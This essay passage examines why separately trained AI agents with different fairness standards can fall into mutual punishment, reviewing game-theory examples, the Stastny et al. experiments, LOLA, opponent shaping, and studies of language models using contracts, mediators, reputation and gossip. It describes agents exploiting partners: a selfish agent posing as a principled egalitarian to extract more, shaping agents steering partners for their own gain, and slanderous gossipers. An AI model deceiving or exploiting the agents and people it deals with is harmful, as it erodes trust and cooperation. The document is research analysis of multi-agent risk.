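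The argument, which Stastny and colleagues set out most fully, applies only to some games. If two people want to attend the same concert and don't care which, they can coordinate using any signal that points to one of the concerts. In a bargaining problem they do care which, but a symmetric game still has an obvious solution. A game is symmetric if, whenever it can produce the payoffs (a, b), it can also produce (b, a). Suppose Bach pays the two players 3 and 2, and Stravinsky pays them 2 and 3. Tossing a coin that both can see gives each of them 2.5 on average, and this is optimal under every impartial welfare function.

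Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the concert game from earlier, has no such solution:

| | Agent 2 picks Bach | Agent 2 picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither agent can gain from a mismatch, so neither is tempted to cheat. The only obstacle is that a utilitarian wants Bach and an egalitarian wants Stravinsky.

Careful reasoning won't settle which of them is right, because each of the usual welfare functions lacks some attractive property. The utilitarian and egalitarian choices change when one agent's payoffs are rescaled. The Nash choice doesn't, but it can leave an agent worse off after the available payoffs have grown. A fourth function, named after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each agent a gain proportional to the most it could gain. It avoids both problems, but its choice between two outcomes can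 depend on a third outcome that nobody chooses. In the example game it gives yet another answer, letting agent 2 defect unpunished in 2 rounds out of 17. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points to the literature on such bargaining solutions as a source of principles for choosing among incompatible ways of cooperating, but this helps only if both agents take the same principle from it.

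An agent trained to follow one standard resembles a negotiator with fixed instructions. In a working draft from March 2021, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A buyer's agent may pay at most $16,000 for a house, and the board that set the limit can't meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the buyer gets the house for $16,000. But if the seller has already committed to $19,000, there is no sale. Two companies that train their systems separately may make such commitments without noticing.

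Greater intelligence might not help either. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of preventing the Cuban missile crisis, because bargaining skill is largely separate from the problem of settling on the same one of several good outcomes. This seems right about choosing a standard. But a more intelligent agent should be better at noticing that its partner has a different standard, and so less likely to mistake the partner for a cheat.

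### Ten rounds of the example game

Suppose that in the example game, agent 1 is a utilitarian that plays tit-for-tat and expects constant cooperation. Agent 2 also plays tit-for-tat, except that it defects in every fifth round, which its egalitarian standard allows. Both know all the payoffs, and neither makes a mistake. Agent 1's moves and payoffs are listed first.

| Round | Moves | Payoffs | Reason |
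|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | C, C | 3, 2 | Both cooperate |
| 5 | C, D | 0, 4 | Agent 2 takes its free defection |
| 6 | D, C | 5, 0 | Agent 1 retaliates, and agent 2 copies agent 1's cooperation in round 5 |
| 7 | C, D | 0, 4 | Agent 2 retaliates for round 6, and agent 1 copies agent 2's cooperation |
| 8 | D, C | 5, 0 | Agent 1 retaliates for round 7 |
| 9 | C, D | 0, 4 | Agent 2 retaliates for round 8 |
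| 10 | D, D | 1, 1 | Agent 1 retaliates for round 9, and agent 2 takes its next free defection |
| 11 onwards | D, D | 1, 1 | Each copies the other's defection |

The first offence comes in round 5 by agent 1's standard and in round 6 by agent 2's. From then on, each agent follows its own rules exactly, which leads to permanent mutual defection. Agent 2's later free defections change nothing, since it is already defecting in every round.

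Each agent would have done better by accepting the other's standard. Agent 1 could have averaged 2.4, and agent 2 could have averaged 2. Instead they get 1 each, the same as two agents that always defect.

The complete collapse depends partly on timing. During the feud, agent 2 defects in every other round, starting with round 5. It would otherwise have cooperated in round 10, so its scheduled defection in that round coincides with agent 1's retaliation. If the free defection came every twelfth round, the interval given by the Nash function, the next one would fall in a round when agent 2 was defecting anyway. The two would then alternate forever, averaging 2.5 and 2. That outcome is much milder, but agent 2 still gets no more than it would from constant cooperation, and agent 1 gets less.

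Harsher strategies lead to lasting mutual defection sooner. If both agents use grim trigger, and each counts any departure from its own standard as a defection, agent 1 defects from round 6 and agent 2 from round 7. Stastny and colleagues prove a more general result for games that repeat a single situation. It applies when the patterns of play that are optimal under two welfare functions are incompatible, neither involving chance, and each agent prefers its own pattern to the payoff it can guarantee itself. In such games, there are strategies, each optimal by its own standard, that eventually hold both agents to no more than that guaranteed payoff.

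The proof relies on strategies of permanent punishment that never starts between agents with the same standard. A developer who tested such agents only with others that share their standard would therefore see perfect cooperation. But the theorem only establishes that these strategies exist, and experiments are needed to find out whether training tends to produce them.

### Why forgiveness does not end the quarrel

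Forgiveness repairs accidental defections well, because neither agent meant them. Agent 2's free defection is different, because agent 2 repeats it every fifth round and believes the defection is its right.

If agent 1 forgives this defection every time, the quarrel ends and both agents average 2.4. This is the egalitarian arrangement, so agent 1 has accepted agent 2's standard. The quarrel also ends if agent 2 instead accepts each retaliation without answering it, as contrite tit-for-tat would after an error. Every five rounds then contain one free defection, one retaliation and three rounds of mutual cooperation, which average 2.8 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. Agent 2 gets no more than it would from constant cooperation, so it has in effect given up its claim.

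Forgiving only some of the defections does not work as a compromise. If agent 1 forgives one in three at random, then on average two of every three free defections that interrupt a spell of cooperation still start a feud. Agent 1 may end that feud by forgiving a later defection, but another free defection follows within five rounds. A selfish partner with agent 2's payoffs could also exploit this leniency.

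To learn that the defections follow a regular pattern, agent 1 would need a longer memory than tit-for-tat, which remembers only one round. It would also have to refrain from retaliating, because a feud would hide the pattern. A defection every fifth round, followed by an attempt to return to cooperation, doesn't look much like greed, but agent 1 would still have to decide whether to accept it.

### How the 2021 experiments worked

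Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning methods known for producing cooperation would fail in this way. They used four games:

- The repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs for both players.
- Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, with the payoffs above.
- The Coin Game, in which Lerer and Peysakhovich had tested their own method.
- A new asymmetric Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. One is a Cooperation coin, which they can collect only by stepping on it together. The other is a Disagreement coin, which only the player of the same colour can collect.

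Going for every Cooperation coin gives the highest total reward in the asymmetric Coin Game, but it benefits one player more than the other. Under a standard that also values equality, the worse-off player can occasionally take a Disagreement coin without being punished. This is essentially the same as agent 2's unpunished defection, except that the moves in this game aren't labelled.

The first learning method is a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat whose cooperative policy can maximise any welfare function, not only the sum of both players' rewards. Stastny and colleagues ran it with two. One was the utilitarian sum. The other, which they call inequity-averse, subtracts a penalty for inequality:

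V₁ + V₂ − β × (the expected gap between the two players' recent rewards)

V₁ and V₂ are the players' total discounted rewards, and β sets how much inequality counts. The modified method also punishes more harshly, by making the partner's reward as small as possible instead of playing selfishly as the original method does.

The second method is learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed for agents that are still learning while they play. An ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment and adjusts its own strategy towards more reward. A LOLA learner also considers how its adjustment will change what the partner learns next. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine the two agents' strategies, agent 1 updates its own by

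θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η are the sizes of the two agents' learning steps. The term δ∇₁V₁ is the ordinary learner's step. In the added term, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's strategy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's strategy changes. Agent 1 therefore shifts towards strategies that lead agent 2 to learn behaviour that benefits agent 1.

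In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners usually end up defecting on each other, but Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA learners discover tit-for-tat by themselves. LOLA has no welfare function, so any cooperative outcome it reaches emerges from training. When both learners use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt.

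Stastny and colleagues tested the trained agents with the partners they had trained with (self-play) and with partners from other training runs (cross-play). Cross-play better models two companies whose systems first meet in deployment. In self-play, two agents can converge on one outcome during training and never learn that another was possible.

To compare games with different payoffs, they gave each result a normalised score. For a welfare function w, it is

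(w of the result − w of complete failure) / (w of the best possible result − w of complete failure)

They calculated this for every welfare function used in the experiment and kept the highest value. In Bach or Stravinsky, a pair that always chooses Bach together scores 1, because its total payoff of 5 is the utilitarian maximum. A pair that never matches scores 0. The measure is deliberately lenient, because a pair scores 1 for fully satisfying either standard, even if one agent wanted the other standard.

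### Failing to coordinate in the matrix game

Both methods did well in the two games with a single cooperative outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, separately trained LOLA agents all cooperated with one another. The results were very different in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. The March 2021 draft by Stastny and colleagues reports the average payoffs per round from 40 training runs of each method.

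| Method and pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, self-play | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, cross-play | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, self-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, cross-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one utilitarian and one inequity-averse | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, self-play | 2.69 | 1.34 |
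| LOLA, cross-play | 1.30 | 0.70 |

Separate training barely hurt the tit-for-tat agents when they shared a standard. When their standards differed, they earned nothing, regardless of which player held which standard. This was much worse than chance, since two players who chose concerts by tossing separate coins would have matched half the time and averaged 1.5 and 0.75.

But the agents weren't punishing each other. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat punishes a partner for what the partner gains by deviating, and in this game neither agent gains from a mismatch. The debit therefore stays low, and one agent keeps choosing Bach while the other keeps choosing Stravinsky. The result supports the claim that different standards can destroy cooperation, but not that reciprocity is to blame, because two agents that couldn't retaliate would have failed in the same way.

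LOLA's results are harder to interpret. Its agents based each move only on the previous round, and the training runs mostly settled on one of three patterns: always Bach, always Stravinsky, or taking turns. These happen to be the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash choices. Agents from different runs averaged slightly less than the coin-tossers. The draft suggests that the agents may have been punishing each other for departing from the expected pattern, since LOLA tends to produce strategies like tit-for-tat, but it doesn't test this directly.

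LOLA's failures also don't require a disagreement about fairness. Stastny and colleagues note that unmodified LOLA would also fail to coordinate in the symmetric version of the game, where all impartial standards of fairness agree. Some of the loss in the asymmetric version may come from separate runs settling on different patterns by chance.

### Punishment in the asymmetric Coin Game

The best evidence for mutual punishment comes from the asymmetric Coin Game. A player gains something by taking a Disagreement coin, so approximate Markov tit-for-tat can count that move as a defection. Stastny and colleagues observed that their agents classified some of their partner's moves as defections and punished them, even though the partner was pursuing an impartial standard. The harshest punishment in this game is to hold back so that neither player collects any coins.

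The normalised scores in cross-play were:

| First player's standard | Second player's standard | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 0.82 |
| Inequity-averse | Inequity-averse | 0.95 |
| Inequity-averse | Utilitarian | 0.92 |
| Utilitarian | Inequity-averse | 0.12 |

The disagreement was disastrous in one direction and harmless in the other. An average of the two mixed pairings, 0.52, would hide this completely.

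The example game suggests why. Suppose the two agents swap standards, so that agent 1 is the egalitarian and agent 2 the utilitarian. Agent 1 would let agent 2 defect one round in five, but agent 2 never does. Both cooperate in every round, so neither has anything to punish. The agents punish each other only when the one with less to gain from cooperation holds the standard that entitles it to more. The asymmetric Coin Game follows the same pattern if the first player is the one that benefits more from Cooperation coins.

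This explanation is an inference from the scores, but if it is right, normative disagreement is less dangerous than it looks in the example game. Two agents can hold different standards for a long time without trouble if each is more generous than the other requires. Unfortunately, the dangerous combination may well be more common, because principals have an obvious reason to prefer the standard that favours them.

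LOLA adds little evidence here. In the asymmetric Coin Game it mostly produced egalitarian agents, and Stastny and colleagues labelled the ones slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian" for the comparison. The two groups hardly differed, so pairing them caused little extra failure. Stastny and colleagues also discarded runs in which neither agent became competent at collecting coins. So the evidence that reciprocal agents punish each other over fairness comes from one method in one game, where the agents held their standards in one of two possible ways.

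### What the limits of the experiments imply

Every agent in the experiments had a correct model of the game and knew its partner's rewards, which made cooperation easier. Without that knowledge, an agent could more easily mistake a fair move for greed. Mistaken beliefs sometimes help cooperation, but there is no general reason to expect them to cancel out a disagreement about fairness, so in this respect the experiments probably understate how hard it is to cooperate.

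The main weakness is that Stastny and colleagues deliberately gave the tit-for-tat agents incompatible standards. The agents clashed, but that is little evidence of how often separately trained systems would end up with incompatible standards. LOLA comes closer to testing this, with mixed results. It reached several different outcomes in Bach or Stravinsky but mostly the same one in the asymmetric Coin Game. Training also doesn't reliably preserve a chosen standard. In Bach or Stravinsky, some tit-for-tat runs with the utilitarian function learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and Stastny and colleagues discarded them. Discarding them was reasonable in an experiment about clashing standards, but it removed cases in which the disagreement might have disappeared by itself.

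The severity of the punishment also depends partly on how the agent is designed. A tit-for-tat agent that responded by playing selfishly, as in the original method, might have reduced its partner's reward less than one that tried to minimise it. A score of 0.12 is therefore better evidence of what can happen than of how bad a typical conflict would be.

The effect of the games' small size is less clear. A game with two concerts leaves little room for compromise, whereas a real negotiation has many terms that the parties can trade against each other. But more terms also create more ways to disagree and more moves that could pass for either a defection or a fair claim. The agents couldn't talk to each other or revise their standards, so the result shouldn't be extended to agents that can do both.

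### What later work has added

Later research on agents that shape each other's learning has made cross-play look harder, even without a dispute about fairness. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) paired agents trained with different methods in a grid version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained with Shaper scored about 16.5 with each other, and agents trained with M-FOS scored about 16.3. When the two met, they scored only 7.3 and 5.1. The game has one obvious cooperative outcome, so Stastny and colleagues' contrast between easy dilemmas and hard bargaining problems may be too sharp. However, not every mixed pairing did badly. These methods also train agents to steer their partners for their own benefit, so the low scores may come from each agent trying to dominate the other.

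*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applied the idea to language models. In one game with two equilibria, ordinary learners settled on one or the other, depending on the training run. A model trained to shape its partner consistently averaged 2.98 a round and held the partner to 1.01. Shaping settles the outcome here, but only by giving the shaper about three times as much as its partner. It doesn't settle the outcome between two shapers whose rewards favor different equilibria.

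Other studies have tested language models on the concert game itself, usually under its older name, Battle of the Sexes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models are surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma but not in coordination games, as the second view would predict. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 played with a partner that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 didn't learn to alternate and kept choosing its preferred option, even when the experimenters changed the payoffs.

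Models differ a good deal, though. *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that all the models it tested improved over the rounds of a repeated game, but by the end Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to perfect coordination while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. These models are several generations old, so the results are better evidence that the problem can occur than that it still does.

Most of this work also does not test the disputed case. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), for instance, uses payoffs of 10 and 7 for one option and 7 and 10 for the other. Taking turns gives each player 8.5 on average and is acceptable under any impartial standard. A model that fails in this game is either favoring its own payoff or unable to coordinate. To test for normative disagreement, researchers would need asymmetric payoffs and two models that follow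 different defensible standards.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test, with groups of language-model agents that have to reach agreement under conflicting requirements. In one case, the agents stayed deadlocked when a neutral participant only summarised the discussion and had no power to decide. Agents with fixed roles also tended to carry on with their own tasks when a conflict arose, and seldom stopped to clarify or renegotiate. This is more like the two concert-goers who never match than the feud in the example game, because the agents get stuck but show no sign in this case of punishing each other for it.

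## The case for agents that change their standard or rely on outside rules

On the third view, agents should keep answering defection with defection, but when agent 2 does something that agent 1's standard forbids, agent 1 should first check whether agent 2 is cheating or following another reasonable standard. Agent 1 should punish cheating, but if the two agents are following different standards, one of them should adjust. If neither will, they need a rule that someone outside the game can enforce.

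### Checking for disagreement before punishing

Stastny and colleagues call a strategy norm-adaptive if it can follow more than one norm and the history of play determines which. Their version extends the tit-for-tat method from their experiments. Each agent's designer chooses a set W of welfare functions in advance, instead of a single one.

1. The agent picks a function from W, at random or by preference, and plays the cooperative policy that maximises it.
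2. When its partner departs from that policy, the agent checks whether the partner is merely following a different welfare function.
3. If so, the agent draws again from W and plays the policy for the function it has drawn. It does not punish.
4. If the partner is really defecting, the agent punishes as before.

In the example game, suppose agent 1's set contains the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian functions, and it starts as a utilitarian. Agent 2 takes its free defection in round 5. An egalitarian would do the same, so agent 1 draws again from its set. Once it draws the egalitarian function, it accepts a defection every fifth round, and both agents average 2.4 instead of the 1 they got from the feud. If agent 2 had also defected in rounds 6 and 7, those defections would not have fit any function in the set, and agent 1 would have punished agent 2.

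The random draw is useful when both agents are flexible. If a utilitarian and an egalitarian each adopted the other's standard, they would clash again. If each instead draws from those two standards with even odds, they match half the time and need two draws on average to agree.

Stastny and colleagues tested the method in the two games where their earlier agents had failed. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of welfare functions did not overlap. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the worst pairing of rigid agents had scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.91 when both players or only the first could follow either standard, and to 0.69 when only the second could.

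So one flexible agent is enough to avoid most of the damage. However, the score doesn't show which agent gave way or how much it lost by doing so. The method still requires information about the partner's rewards, and it limits the agent to standards that its designer thought of. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate together about which principles to use, but did not try this.

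### What flexibility costs

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a utilitarian agent 1 prefers Bach (4, 1) and an egalitarian agent 2 prefers Stravinsky (2, 2). A flexible agent 1 that meets a rigid agent 2 ends up at Stravinsky and gets 2, which is better than nothing but less than the 4 that a rigid agent 1 gets with a flexible agent 2.

Stastny and colleagues argue that adding standards to an agent's set leaves neither agent worse off. This is right if the partner is rigid. If the partner is also flexible, the result depends on how the two agents divide the outcomes. The following illustration assumes they attend each concert half the time, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. Each principal chooses whether to deploy a rigid or a flexible agent without seeing the other's choice.

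| | Agent 2 is rigid | Agent 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is rigid | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Agent 1 is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of chicken, in which an agent does best to be flexible if the other is rigid and rigid if the other is flexible. There are two equilibria in which one agent is rigid and the other gives way. Each principal prefers the one in which its own agent is rigid, so choosing between them is another bargaining problem.

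The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each principal chooses at random with odds that leave the other indifferent. If agent 2 is rigid with probability p, a rigid agent 1 expects 4(1 − p) and a flexible one expects 2p + 3(1 − p), which are equal when p = 1/3. If agent 1 is rigid with probability r, a rigid agent 2 expects 2(1 − r) and a flexible one expects r + 1.5(1 − r), which are equal when r = 1/3. Both agents are therefore rigid in one case in nine, and bargaining then fails. Agent 1's expected payoff is about 2.67 and agent 2's is about 1.33, compared with 3 and 1.5 if both were always flexible.

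How often bargaining fails depends on how bad failure is. If each agent lost 2 points when bargaining failed, instead of getting nothing, agent 1 would be rigid with probability 1/7 and agent 2 with probability 1/5, and bargaining would fail in only one case in 35. So the principals take fewer risks when more is at stake, but they still take some.

Stastny and colleagues describe a more general tradeoff between robustness (cooperating with many kinds of partner) and exploitability. Suppose agent 1 plays its half of an equilibrium in which both always choose Bach. Agent 2 can't gain by departing from an equilibrium, so it gets at most 1 from holding out for Stravinsky. Likewise, if agent 2 plays its half of an equilibrium in which both always choose Stravinsky, agent 1 gets at most 2 from holding out for Bach. If both agents are flexible and split the concerts, agent 1 gets 3 and agent 2 gets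 1.5, which is more than either could get by holding out against a rigid partner. But a flexible agent also gives a rigid partner more for holding out than that partner would get by going along, so an exploiter can gain by holding out.

### An exploiter that poses as a principled partner

A selfish agent 2 in the example game could claim to be an egalitarian, take one free defection every five rounds, and average 2.4 instead of 2. It could also take one every four rounds. Agent 1 would then average 3 − 3/4 = 2.25, and agent 2 would average 2 + 2/4 = 2.5.

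Agent 1 can test this claim against the two requirements for a defensible welfare function, impartiality and Pareto-optimality. With one free round in four, agent 1 gets 2.25 and agent 2 gets 2.5. An impartial function gives the same score to the swapped payoffs, 2.5 for agent 1 and 2.25 for agent 2. But if agent 2 defected in only one round in six, agent 1 would get 2.5 and agent 2 about 2.33, which is better for agent 2 than the swapped payoffs and no worse for agent 1. A function that meets both requirements must therefore rank one free round in six above one in four, so it can't choose one in four.

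Agent 2 can get around this test by disputing the scale. At one round in four, agent 1 gains 1.25 over mutual defection and agent 2 gains 1.5. If agent 2 insists that its points are worth only five-sixths as much as agent 1's, the two gains are equal and the claim looks egalitarian. Agent 1 can't check the relative value of their points from the payoff table.

Whether agent 1 should accept a doubtful claim depends on how many of the partners making such claims are sincere. Suppose a sincere agent 2 never backs down, so refusing its claim leads to mutual defection and a payoff of 1. A bluffer soon gives in, and agent 1 then gets 3. If a share s of partners are sincere, refusing is worth s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s on average. Accepting one free round in five is worth 2.4, so agent 1 should accept if s is above 0.3. For one free round in four, the threshold is 0.375. These figures ignore the rounds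 that agent 1 loses while it waits for a bluffer to give in. They also treat s as fixed, although an agent known to accept such claims will probably attract more bluffers.

A fixed set of standards at least limits the loss. Suppose agent 1 has settled its scale in advance, and the egalitarian function on that scale is the least favourable standard in its set. Then no partner can push agent 1 below 2.4 by appealing to fairness. Adding more standards makes the agent compatible with more sincere partners, but also gives bluffers more to choose from.

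### Learning what the partner wants

An agent can also be wrong about whether there is anything to cooperate on. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies an agent that meets unfamiliar teammates whose goals may or may not overlap with its own. A goal is worth pursuing if it rewards the agent and the agent can achieve it alone or share it with a teammate. The agent sees only a noisy signal of its teammates' goals.

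The GRILL method separates how to do something from whether to do it. Every agent collects an apple the same way, but whether an agent goes for the apple depends on what both agents want.

1. GRILL first learns by imitation from recordings of other agents. It divides the recordings into stretches, sorts these by the goal that each seems to pursue, and learns which actions lead to that goal. Nobody tells it what the goals were.
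2. It then learns by trial and error which goal to pursue, given its surroundings and the signal from its teammate.

A variant called GRILL-M also learns to predict the teammate's actions, which gives it a second source of information about the teammate's goals.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested both versions in two grid games. In the first, two agents could meet in one of four corners, each of which gave a reward of 1 or 0 depending on the agent. Either agent could instead go to the centre alone for a reward of 0.2. In the second, they collected apples, oranges and plums, and some of the fruit took both agents to collect. The researchers trained each method 20 times and compared it with three others, two of them designed to model teammates.

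All the methods did about equally well in the corner game when the agents shared at least one goal. When they shared none, agents using each of the methods sometimes waited in a corner for a teammate who had no reason to come. The right choice was to go to the centre, which a standard learning method with no model of its teammate did less than 30% of the time. GRILL did better, and its lead was larger in the fruit game, where it tried for worthwhile goals over 90% of the time. But it also passed up achievable joint goals slightly more often than the other methods did.

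Predicting the teammate's actions became more useful as the signal got worse. In the fruit game, GRILL-M earned 5.5% more than GRILL with the usual small amount of noise, 95% more with heavy noise and 143% more with no signal. This suggests that an agent can learn a lot about its partner's goals from behaviour alone, at least when the partner isn't trying to mislead it.

The signal was noisy but honest, and the teammates had no reason to disguise what they wanted. They also didn't disagree about how to divide a reward, since each agent's payoff from a goal was fixed. GRILL therefore addresses wrong beliefs about a partner's goals, as in the perceptual dilemma, but offers little help with different standards of fairness. It might stop an agent from treating a partner with other goals as a defector, but it doesn't determine which of two cooperative outcomes to aim for.

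### Contracts and mediators

Outside rules can reduce how much agents need to monitor each other. How much enforcement the rules need depends on the game. In the concert game, an outsider could announce "Bach" or "Stravinsky". If each agent expected the other to follow the announcement, neither would gain by ignoring it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an announcement would achieve nothing, because each agent would still do better by defecting.

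A contract changes the payoffs by requiring payments that depend on the players' moves. In the example game, it might require an agent that defects alone to pay the other 3 points. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 then gets 3 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Agent 2 also does better by cooperating, whatever agent 1 does, so neither agent has to trust the other or expect another round. But someone has to verify the moves and enforce the payment.

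Transfers can also settle the argument about fairness. Suppose the agents can transfer points one for one, as they could with money, and agent 1 gives agent 2 half a point in every round of mutual cooperation. Both then get 2.5, which beats the 2.4 they get when agent 2 takes free defections. The total is still 5, so the outcome satisfies the utilitarian standard. The gains are equal, as the egalitarian standard requires, and the Nash product is at its highest. The standards conflicted only because letting agent 2 defect was a wasteful way to compensate it. A principal that chose the utilitarian standard because it yielded 3 points may still object, and many payoffs can't be transferred one for one.

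A mediator makes moves for the agents that delegate to it, following a plan it publishes beforehand. For instance, it might cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If agent 2 delegates, agent 1 then gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. The agents need a third party they trust to follow the plan, but nobody has to collect payments. A plan can also include free defections for agent 2, so the agents still have to agree on which plan to use.

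In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation. They used six language models, all from 2024 or 2025, and told each to maximise its own points. The models played four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game between an investor and a business, and a traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other. In repeated play, δ was 0.8 and the models saw the last three rounds. For contracts and mediators, each model proposed one, and the models then voted on which to use.

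A score of 0 in the table means everyone defects, and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Who enforces it | Average score, all six models | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The two agents, by punishing each other | 0.59 | 0.99 |
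| Reputation, partner's own record | A record-keeper, and the agents who act on the record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | The same | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | A third party that moves for the agents | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Someone who can verify moves and enforce payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Outside enforcement helped most where reciprocity is hard to manage. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition recovered 77% of the possible gain and contracts recovered 84%. In the public goods game, where an agent can't punish one free-rider without also hurting the third player, repetition recovered 33% and contracts recovered 88%. After selection had made the weaker models rare, reciprocity alone worked about as well as enforceable contracts, which supports the first view. But the simulation only changed how common the six models were and did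 not train any of them to find new ways of cheating.

Contracts also introduced problems. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation would have earned it, because other players paid it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, with wide variation between runs, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice. So an agent can be exploited through the terms of a contract as well as through its leniency. Contracts may also be too complicated for weaker models. In a separate test game where cooperation is already an equilibrium, GPT-4o and the small Qwen model failed to cooperate reliably only when the mechanism was contracts.

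The comparison doesn't test disagreement about fairness, because full cooperation gives every player the same payoff in all four games. Players usually had an obvious contract to propose, and in most settings at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. With the example game's payoffs, a utilitarian and an egalitarian might each have voted only for its own proposal. *CoopEval* breaks ties at random, which would give them a contract if both then accepted the winner, but they are free to reject it.

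### Reputation and graduated sanctions

Reputation lets agents reciprocate even if they never meet twice. Agent 1 helps agent 2 because agent 2 has helped others, and a defector loses the help of future partners. Reputation could also expose the exploiter described above, since an agent that claims to be an egalitarian should have a record of following that standard when doing so left it worse off.

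Onlookers have to judge each dispute, and they can disagree about who defected. Suppose agent 2 takes a free defection and agent 1 retaliates. A utilitarian onlooker marks agent 2 as a defector, and an egalitarian onlooker marks agent 1. The onlookers then treat the two agents differently, so the disagreement spreads to the whole group.

Even with a shared standard, onlookers need to distinguish defection from justified punishment. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be stable under a rule that marks an agent as bad only if it defects against partners in good standing. Applying this rule to an agent requires the records of its earlier partners. But the language models cooperated less when they had those records than when they saw only their current partner's record. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had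 no record at all, so they were hardly using reputation as the theory assumes.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had much more success with gossip. Their agents played a game in which a donor can pay a cost c to give someone else a larger benefit b, and no pair meets twice. The recipient then tells the whole group what the donor did, in one of five tones: praise, neutral reporting, mockery, complaint or criticism. No central authority checks the messages. In theory, gossip can sustain cooperation if δ is at least c/b, so if helping costs 1 and is worth 5 to the recipient, δ must be at least 0.2.

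Without gossip, six of the eight language models never helped anyone. With it, the models helped in 60% to 100% of rounds when δ was 0.99. Some models also responded to the incentive as the theory predicts. OpenAI's o4-mini helped in 98% of rounds when δ was 0.99 and 1% when it was 0.1. The agents increasingly refused to help a player that always defected. When Zhu and colleagues added two defectors who praised each other and slandered everyone else, most models still earned more than the slanderers.

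Zhu and colleagues also replaced the gossip with a signal of 1 or 0. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the two numbers, and even with an agreed meaning, several models did worse than with gossip. The words in the gossip seem to have helped the agents agree on what counts as good behaviour, but they had little to disagree about because helping was the only cooperative act in this game.

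Critical gossip is a mild sanction that can lead to a harsher one, the loss of future help. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, found that long-lasting arrangements often use graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences. In the example game, agent 1 might answer agent 2's first unexpected defection with a warning, and any later one with three rounds of mutual defection, which is enough to deter a patient agent 2. A selfish agent 2 would gain 2 points only once, and a sincere egalitarian would learn which of its moves agent 1 objects to before a feud begins. By giving only a warning, agent 1 accepts the loss of 3 points in that round. If agent 2 persists because it believes the defection is fair, larger penalties only restart the feud, unless both agents accept whoever sets the penalties as the judge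 of what is fair.

### Making failure less costly

Some proposals try to limit the harm from the disagreement without resolving it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) examines how agents that can base their decisions on each other's inner workings could lose less when they fail to settle on the same outcome. Its reference point, the Pareto meet minimum, gives each agent the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the concert game this is 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, whereas both get nothing if they choose different concerts. The agents need a reliable way to inspect each other, which competing companies may be reluctant to allow.

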